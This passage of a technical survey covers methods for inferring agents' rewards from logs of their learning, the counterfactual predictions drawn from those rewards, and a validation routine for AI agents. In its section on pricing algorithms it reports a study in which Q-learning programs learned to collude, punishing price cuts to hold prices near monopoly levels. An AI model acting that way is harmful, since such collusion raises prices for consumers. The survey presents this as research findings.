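When the analyst knows how the agents learn, the changes in their behaviour become evidence. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, recover a shared payoff mechanism, such as a platform's hidden rule for rewarding its users, from complete records of agents learning under it. In their model, each agent keeps a score for every action and updates all the scores after each round:

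new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × payoff against the others' latest actions,

where α is here the learning rate. The agent then chooses through a softmax of the scores, with some random exploration. For a candidate mechanism, the analyst computes what every possible action would have earned against the others' recorded actions, updates the scores through the whole log, and calculates the probability of each action taken. The best mechanism is the one that makes the log most likely.

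In the outdated-belief example, an analyst who knows the learning rule can correct the estimate by reconstructing agent 1's running average of agent 2's use. If that average is 0.2, the equation becomes 0.6 = 1 + 0.2θ, which gives the correct θ of −2. The correction depends on using the right rule. If the assumed learning rate were too high and the running average came out at 0.25, the estimate would be −1.6.

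Agents' behaviour while they learn can also reveal rewards that can't be inferred from equilibrium play, such as the stake θ in matching pennies. If player 2 has recently chosen heads 60% of the time, player 1's log-odds of choosing heads are 0.2θ/σ, so player 1's choices depend on the stake.

An and Du prove that their model determines payoff differences but not payoff levels. They tested the method on simulated learners facing congestion tolls, subsidies and mechanisms represented by neural networks, with up to a hundred participants. The method assumes that agents choose independently given their scores, so copies of an agent that share random errors would violate this assumption.

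The method in *Data-Driven Behaviour Estimation in Parametric Games* (Maddux, Pagan and colleagues, 2022) requires much less knowledge of the learning rule. It assumes only that each agent's new action would have been roughly as good as its old one, or better, against the others' previous actions. If rewards are linear in θ, a linear programme finds every θ that minimises the worst violation of this assumption. Maddux and colleagues applied the method to advertising spending by Coca-Cola and Pepsi. An agent that explores at random breaks the assumption whenever it tries an inferior action, and a single such move can change the result because the method minimises the worst violation rather than the average.

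### Paying the agents

An analyst who can change the rewards during learning can induce informative behaviour instead of waiting for it. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a principal that pays agents according to their actions and sends them signals. The agents can use any learning algorithm with low regret, and one central program may even choose all their actions.

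A learning agent responds to past payments as well as the current one, so it may switch late when the principal raises the payment for an action. The principal therefore can't reliably infer the agent's rewards from the payment at which it switches. Zhang and colleagues instead set up a zero-sum game, in which the agent maximises its reward plus the payment while the principal adjusts payments to minimise that total. In equilibrium, the payments exactly offset the differences in reward between the agent's actions, so the principal can recover those differences by averaging the payments over time. With several agents, the principal can use the signals to study one agent at a time while directing the others.

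Suppose agent 1's draw in the shared-resource game were always 0.5. To make agent 1 indifferent between using the resource and staying out, the principal has to pay it an extra 1.5 for using the resource when agent 2 uses it, and an extra 0.5 for staying out when agent 2 stays out. Agent 2's use therefore lowers agent 1's incentive to use the resource by 2, so θ = −2.

The number of rounds needed is polynomial in the number of joint actions and grows as 1/ε² with the desired precision ε, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. Adding agents also raises the number of rounds quickly, because each new agent multiplies the number of joint actions. For AI systems, a payment is an addition to the agent's training reward. The analyst therefore needs control over training, since a network with frozen weights would not respond to payments.

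### Data close to an equilibrium

If learning has nearly finished, the remaining departures from equilibrium may be small and irregular. In *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria*, Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan (2026) choose the θ that minimises the total amount agents could gain by deviating one at a time, averaged over observations. This loss is convex when rewards are linear in θ, and computing it requires only each agent's best response. Goktas and colleagues' method minimises a similar total for observed policies.

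Feik and colleagues also show when a small loss guarantees good predictions:

(μ − L/2) × squared distance to the nearest predicted equilibrium ≤ loss.

Here L limits how sharply an agent's payoff can curve in its own action, and μ measures how strongly the agents' combined incentives pull play back towards equilibrium. The guarantee is useful only if μ is greater than L/2. In the shared-resource game, L is 1 and μ is 1 minus the size of the penalty, so the guarantee is useful only for penalties below one half.

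In simulations with 20 firms selling in seven markets, the method remained accurate when the observations were noisy, while a standard method based on first-order conditions gave degenerate estimates. But outdated beliefs introduce a systematic error, which is harder to handle than noise. When both agents in the shared-resource game act on such beliefs, minimising the loss gives θ = −1.13.

| Approach | What the analyst must know or assume | What the analyst needs | Result |
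|---|---|---|---|
| Nekipelov and colleagues; Lomys and Magnolfi | A limit on regret | A long log | Bounds |
| Aguirregabiria and Magesan | Situations where beliefs are correct | A variable that affects only the other agent's reward | Rewards and beliefs |
| An and Du | The learning rule | The whole trajectory | Payoff differences |
| Maddux and colleagues | Each move is roughly an improvement | The sequence of moves | A set of rewards |
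| Zhang and colleagues | Regret is low | Power to pay and signal agents while they learn | Payoff differences |
| Feik and colleagues | Play is close to equilibrium | Observed actions in varied conditions | Rewards up to scale, if the data identify them |

### Where pricing algorithms end up

Even when learning stops, the agents may not have reached an equilibrium that an analyst can use. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied this in simulated markets where Q-learning programs set prices. Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each state and updates one entry at a time. In the basic version of the simulation, two programs each chose among 15 prices and remembered both prices from the previous period, so the game had 225 states.

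Because each program learns while the other is changing, no theorem guarantees they will settle. In practice they did in nearly all sessions, typically after several hundred thousand to a few million periods. In the setting Calvano and colleagues examined most closely, the average profit was 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The programs had learned to punish price cuts and then return gradually to high prices.

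The test for equilibrium was to hold one program's final policy fixed and compute the other's best response to it. In about half of the sessions, both programs were responding optimally in the states they actually reached, and the average loss from not doing so was only 0.2%. The share was 67% among sessions where both prices were constant and 2.5% among those where prices cycled over three or more periods. The programs were very rarely optimal in all 225 states, which a Markov perfect equilibrium requires, although the average loss across all states was below 2%.

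So play was often close to an equilibrium, but it would be hard to infer rewards from a log of it. Once exploration ends, every choice probability is 0 or 1, which gives only inequalities on the rewards. If prices are constant, the log also contains just one of the 225 states and does not show the punishments that make high prices worthwhile.

An analyst who overlooked these punishments would get the costs wrong. The true marginal cost in this market is 1, and the average profit is what the firms would earn if both charged about 1.77. An analyst who knew demand but assumed that firms compete only for current profit would infer a cost of about 1.34 from that price. Calculating regret would not reveal the mistake, because at a cost of 1.34 neither firm could have earned more with another fixed price. At the true cost, a firm would appear to raise its profit by about 9% by cutting its price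 to 1.60, but this comparison ignores its rival's reaction. Lomys and Magnolfi therefore recommend their method mainly for markets with many sellers, where collusion is less of a concern.

An analyst with access to the programs can query all 225 states and find the punishments. The analyst can then use Bajari, Benkard and Levin's inequalities to compare each policy with alternatives over the whole future, allowing for small losses. Each session still has to be treated separately, because 28% of sessions ended with both firms charging the same constant price, 37% with the firms charging different constant prices, and the rest with price cycles.

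### Checking for drift and for gains from deviating

The analyst first needs to check whether the policies are still changing. An analyst who has only a log can split it into time windows and apply Otsu and colleagues' pooling tests, treating each window as a market. These tests can miss slow drift. In the earlier example of the agents drifting apart, the difference in agent 1's average rate of use between the two halves of the log is 0.04, with a standard error of 0.10. An analyst who has saved copies of the networks can compare action probabilities directly on a fixed set of states. The set should include rarely visited states, because a policy can settle on its usual path while it is still changing elsewhere. Calvano and colleagues required each program's preferred action to stay the same in every state for 100,000 periods.

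A stable policy may still be based on an outdated belief, so the analyst should also check whether any agent could gain by deviating. This check can be circular if it uses the estimated rewards. In the outdated-belief example, agent 1 has nothing to gain if θ is −1.2, because the analyst chose that value to make agent 1's behaviour optimal. The check becomes informative if the model has more equations than unknowns, or if the analyst knows part of the true reward.

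If the analyst can resume training, a better test is to freeze all the other agents and let one continue learning with its original reward, which the analyst does not need to know. In the example, agent 1's rate of use would fall from 0.6 towards 1/3, showing that its logged policy was not a best response. If the policy does not change, it may be a best response, or the algorithm may have stopped exploring. Restarting exploration, or training a fresh agent in the same role, helps distinguish these cases. The analyst should repeat the test for each agent and use the equilibrium-based estimators only if no agent's policy changes much.

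## Predicting behaviour from the recovered rewards

Recovered rewards help predict what agents will do in conditions that a log of their past behaviour does not cover. In familiar conditions, the log alone is often enough. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had hardly varied, so no one could tell from past data how buyers would respond to a lower tax. Gillingham and co-authors estimated buyers' preferences and used them to compute the market's equilibrium at other tax rates.

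Using the recovered rewards to predict behaviour after the game changes assumes that the agents adjust to the change. A program with frozen weights does not adjust, so in familiar states its old action probabilities remain the best forecast. Its reward becomes useful for prediction if someone retrains it or if it keeps learning in deployment. Even then, correct rewards may not determine what the agents will do, because the new game may have several equilibria.

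### Correct rewards, several forecasts

Suppose the penalty in the shared-resource game falls from 2 to 1.5. The new game has the equilibria (0.4, 0.4), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A log from the old symmetric equilibrium records play before the change, but the agents could play any of these three afterwards. Agent 1 might use the resource 40% of the time, always, or never. The average number of users is much less uncertain, since it is 0.8 in the first equilibrium and 1 in the other two.

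Blevins and Jeong measured this ambiguity in their two-firm entry game. They took 10,000 parameter combinations with several equilibria, at least one of them stable, and introduced a subsidy that lowered the cost of entry. For each combination, they searched for all the equilibria of the new game and recorded how much the subsidy's predicted effects differed between them. The table gives the median difference among the games that still had several equilibria.

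| Subsidy | Games that still have several equilibria | Share of time both firms are active, all equilibria | Same share, stable equilibria only | Share of time firm 1 is active, stable equilibria only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86% | 0.13 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.13 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 1.0 | 53% | 0.14 | 0 | 0.80 |

A larger subsidy makes it less common for a game to have several equilibria. Where several remain, predicting which firm will be active is as hard as it was before the subsidy, when the median gap was 0.81. Aggregate predictions barely depend on which of the mirror-image stable equilibria is chosen, except in a few games with three stable equilibria, where the predicted share of time with both firms active can differ by as much as 0.34. Blevins and Jeong caution that aggregates may also depend on the equilibrium when the firms are not identical.

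Some changes remove the problem of multiple equilibria. A subsidy that makes the entry cost fully recoverable on exit left a unique equilibrium in 78% of the games to which it applied. In 61% of them, Blevins and Jeong could establish uniqueness from a formula, without a search.

### Choosing an equilibrium, or avoiding the choice

One approach is to follow the old equilibrium as the rewards change. Aguirregabiria (2009), in *A Method for Implementing Counterfactual Experiments in Models with Multiple Equilibria*, assumes that the agents' choice of equilibrium does not jump when the rewards change slightly, and that their type of equilibrium still exists after the full change. If the reward parameters move from θ to θ*, the new choice probabilities are then approximately

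P* ≈ P + (I − Ψ_P)⁻¹ Ψ_θ (θ* − θ),

where Ψ_P and Ψ_θ are the derivatives of the best responses with respect to the choice probabilities and the rewards. The analyst can compute everything on the right-hand side at the old equilibrium. In the shared-resource example, the formula moves both agents from 0.333 to 0.389, close to the exact value of 0.4.

For larger changes, Aguirregabiria uses this approximation as the starting point for repeated best responses. This works only if the new equilibrium is stable and the starting point is close enough to it. The equilibrium at 0.4 is unstable, so best responses would move away from it, and the analyst would need a Newton solver instead.

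Choosing the new equilibrium closest to the agents' old behaviour, or repeating best responses from that behaviour, is simpler but can pick the wrong equilibrium. Suppose two agents respond to each other as in the matching game, and a change moves their high equilibrium from 0.6 to 0.9 and their unstable middle one from 0.3 to 0.65. Agents who stay in the high equilibrium end up at 0.9. But the new equilibrium closest to 0.6 is 0.65, and repeated best responses from 0.6 would lead to the low equilibrium, because 0.6 is now below the middle one.

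An analyst who doesn't want to choose one equilibrium can report the range of predictions over all of them. This assumes only that the agents will reach some equilibrium and that the search has found them all. Aguirregabiria considers the approach of limited use because different equilibria often give contradictory predictions. It worked better in Lee and Pakes's (2009) *Multiple Equilibria and Selection by Learning in an Applied Setting*, which studied how seven banks in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, would redistribute their cash machines after a merger and a cost shock. Of 170,544 possible allocations, at most three were equilibria at any given cost, and each bank's number of machines differed by at most one across those equilibria.

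The banks differed in their branches and services, which kept the number of equilibria small. Lee and Pakes note that if the banks had been identical, one of these equilibria would have implied at least 210 equilibria, because any bank could take any role. Copies of one AI model are closer to identical banks, so the range of predicted behaviour for an individual copy may be too wide to be useful.

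The analyst can also give each equilibrium a weight and average the predictions, which assumes that the weights are known. With weights of one half on (1, 0) and (0, 1), the prediction is that agent 1 will use the resource half the time. That may be correct on average over many training runs, but it would be wrong for each individual run.

Simulated learning can supply the weight on each equilibrium. The analyst starts the agents from their old policies, gives them the new payoffs, and counts how often they reach each equilibrium. The result depends on the assumed learning rule. With one set of costs, the simulated banks in Lee and Pakes reached the same equilibrium in 89% of runs when each responded to its rivals' latest choices, but in only 47% when each responded to the whole history of play since the merger. Lee and Pakes had no evidence on which rule real banks follow. This approach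 suits AI agents better than firms because an AI developer can run the actual training code instead of assuming a learning rule.

### Which predictions survive a wrong normalisation

The forecasts so far assume that the rewards are correct. Whether a wrong normalisation matters depends on the prediction.

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, study firms with an entry cost, a fixed cost of operating and a scrap value, which a firm receives when it leaves. Behaviour does not determine all three, so analysts often set the scrap value to zero. The estimated entry cost then equals the true entry cost minus the scrap value. If the true values are 10 and 6, the estimate is 4. A subsidy of 2.5 per entry has the same effect in the estimated model as in the true one, but a subsidy of 25% of the entry cost would be worth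 2.5 to the real firm and only 1 in the estimated model.

The fishing example illustrates the resulting errors in behaviour. The table shows how often the agent will fish when the stock is full, as predicted by three of the reward functions that fit the original log with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Change | Waiting pays 0 | Shaped | Log of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
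| Fee of 0.5 whenever the agent fishes | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Reward for fishing a full stock halves | 46% | 37% | 56% |
| Stock is always full next period | 63% | 81% | 50% |

All three models make the same prediction for the fee, because it subtracts the same known amount from each reward. Halving the reward changes each one by a different amount. The third reward is negative, so halving raises it, and that model predicts more fishing. The three predictions differ most for the last change, the second fishery from the earlier example.

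Aguirregabiria and Suzuki prove that a single agent's behaviour can be predicted correctly from the recovered rewards after a known additive change to those rewards, but generally not after a change in the discount factor or the transition probabilities. In their numerical example, average land prices fall by a tenth. At any given current price, firms now expect lower prices later, so new firms delay entry and existing ones leave sooner. A model that wrongly sets the scrap value to zero predicts that new firms enter sooner and existing ones stay longer.

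*Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for predictions of behaviour to be valid under a much wider range of changes. Predictions remain valid if the change removes an action, but generally not if it gives one group of agents another group's payoffs. Using a reward formula with a few parameters can make more predictions reliable if the formula is correct. Predicting how much better or worse off an agent will be requires stronger conditions than predicting its behaviour.

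They also compared two models of how US landowners decide whether to plant crops. The first model set some of the costs of switching land use to zero, and the second estimated them partly from land sale prices. Both models predicted the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but they predicted changes in opposite directions when the cost of replanting rose, as it might under a fertiliser tax.

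When a prediction depends on the normalisation, the analyst can report a range of predictions instead of relying on one choice of rewards. Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, compute the highest and lowest predictions over all rewards that fit the data and satisfy mild restrictions, such as non-negative entry costs. They applied this method to an earlier study, which had found that subsidising export revenue gives the best return and subsidising entry into exporting the worst. The ranking held under weaker assumptions than the original ones, but only if scrap values did not vary between states. Their method is for single agents, and in a game the range would have to cover the possible equilibria as well as the possible rewards.

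### Additive changes are less safe in games

A known fee changes each agent's payoff by a known amount, but it also changes how the other agents behave. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2017), in *On the non-identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete games*, show the consequences in Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler's two-firm entry game. They construct a false reward function that produces the same equilibrium as the true one, then raise the entry cost by 0.25 in both models. The table gives a firm's probability of entering an empty market.

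| | True rewards | False rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.576 | 0.576 |
| Higher entry cost, rival's policy unchanged | 0.527 | 0.527 |
| Higher entry cost, new equilibrium | 0.634 | 0.516 |

The models with the true and false rewards predict the same behaviour until the rival responds to a higher entry cost. Under the true rewards, a firm alone in the market earns a good profit, and the higher cost helps keep rivals out, so entry into an empty market rises. Under the false rewards, a firm alone in the market earns nothing, and entry falls. Kalouptsidi and colleagues always select a symmetric equilibrium, so the difference is not caused by multiple equilibria.

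The shared-resource game has the same problem if the analyst must also estimate α, the extra reward for using the resource, because the false values α = −2/3 and θ = 0 fit the symmetric log as well as the true ones do. If both agents must pay a fee of 0.1 to use the resource, both models predict that each agent will use it 23% of the time, assuming the other agent's behaviour stays the same. In the new symmetric equilibrium, the true rate is 30%, because each agent benefits when the other uses the resource less. The false model still predicts 23% because it leaves out this benefit.

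Kalouptsidi and colleagues conjecture that, without further restrictions, practically all predictions of interest in dynamic games have this weakness. But their false model gets the rival's effect wrong. A wrong scrap value alone does less harm if the true scrap value depends only on the firm's own status and on outside conditions. The error then amounts to a shaping term that doesn't involve the rivals, so it doesn't change the best response to any rival policy. A known fee then leads to the same equilibria as under the true rewards. An analyst predicting the effects of fees and subsidies in a game should therefore put most effort into estimating how agents affect one another, for instance by finding a variable that affects only one agent's reward.

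### Reusing a reward learned by IRL

Economists usually estimate rewards to predict the effects of a policy change. According to Rawat and Rust, IRL researchers mainly want to train new agents, including for situations that the demonstrations do not cover. That use also requires the reward to be right in situations outside the log, so a reward that reproduces the logged behaviour perfectly may still train an agent to do the wrong thing.

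In the matching game, for example, if the observed agents choose A 93% of the time, MA-AIRL may learn only the logarithm of their policy as the reward. If a developer trains a new agent on this reward and pairs it with a partner that always chooses B, the new agent still chooses A 93% of the time, because its reward does not depend on its partner. An agent with the true reward would choose B 95% of the time.

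Changed dynamics cause the same kind of failure, as the last row of the fishing table shows. Holding out part of the log as a test set would not reveal either problem, since the opponents and the dynamics are the same in both parts. Detecting these failures requires a test with different opponents or dynamics.

### A validation routine for AI agents

AI developers can know the true payoffs of agents they train themselves and can rerun those agents under new rules, which economists can rarely do with firms and markets. Developers can therefore test both whether the method recovers the true payoffs and whether it correctly predicts behaviour under the new rules. Blevins and Jeong's simulations cover the first part of this test by recovering known parameters from simulated play.

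1. Build several games that resemble the one of interest, and choose the rewards. Include some games with several equilibria. Train agents with the same algorithm and network design as the real ones, using many random seeds, and check that no agent could gain much by deviating. Otherwise incomplete training will look like a failure to recover the rewards.
2. Record about as much data as the real log contains. Recover the rewards without using the true values, even as starting points for the search, and treat each training run as a separate group.
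3. Change the game in several ways: add a known fee, scale a reward, alter the dynamics, and replace one agent with a fixed policy. Write down the forecast for each change, and the rule for choosing an equilibrium, before retraining anything.
4. Retrain the agents in the changed games with their true rewards, once from their old policies and once from scratch. If the two give different results, the outcome depends on the agents' history.
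5. Compare actual play with the forecast, with the old policies left unchanged, and with a forecast that uses the true rewards and the same equilibrium rule.

A forecast from the true rewards helps show where a prediction error comes from. Suppose the true penalty in the shared-resource game is 2, but NPL estimates it as 1. The test then refunds 0.5 to each agent whenever both use the resource, which lowers the penalty in the analyst's model to 0.5. The model predicts that each agent will use the resource 67% of the time. If one network controls both agents, each uses it 40% of the time after retraining. The true rewards also predict 40% in the symmetric equilibrium, so the error comes from the recovered reward.

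If each agent has its own network, retraining may instead end at (1, 0). The forecast from the true rewards then fails too, which shows that the equilibrium rule is wrong. For agent 1, the wrong reward gives a closer forecast (67%) than the true rewards do (40%), so a score based on one agent in one run could favour the worse estimate. The analyst should score every agent over many runs, and score predictions of totals separately from predictions of which agent does what.
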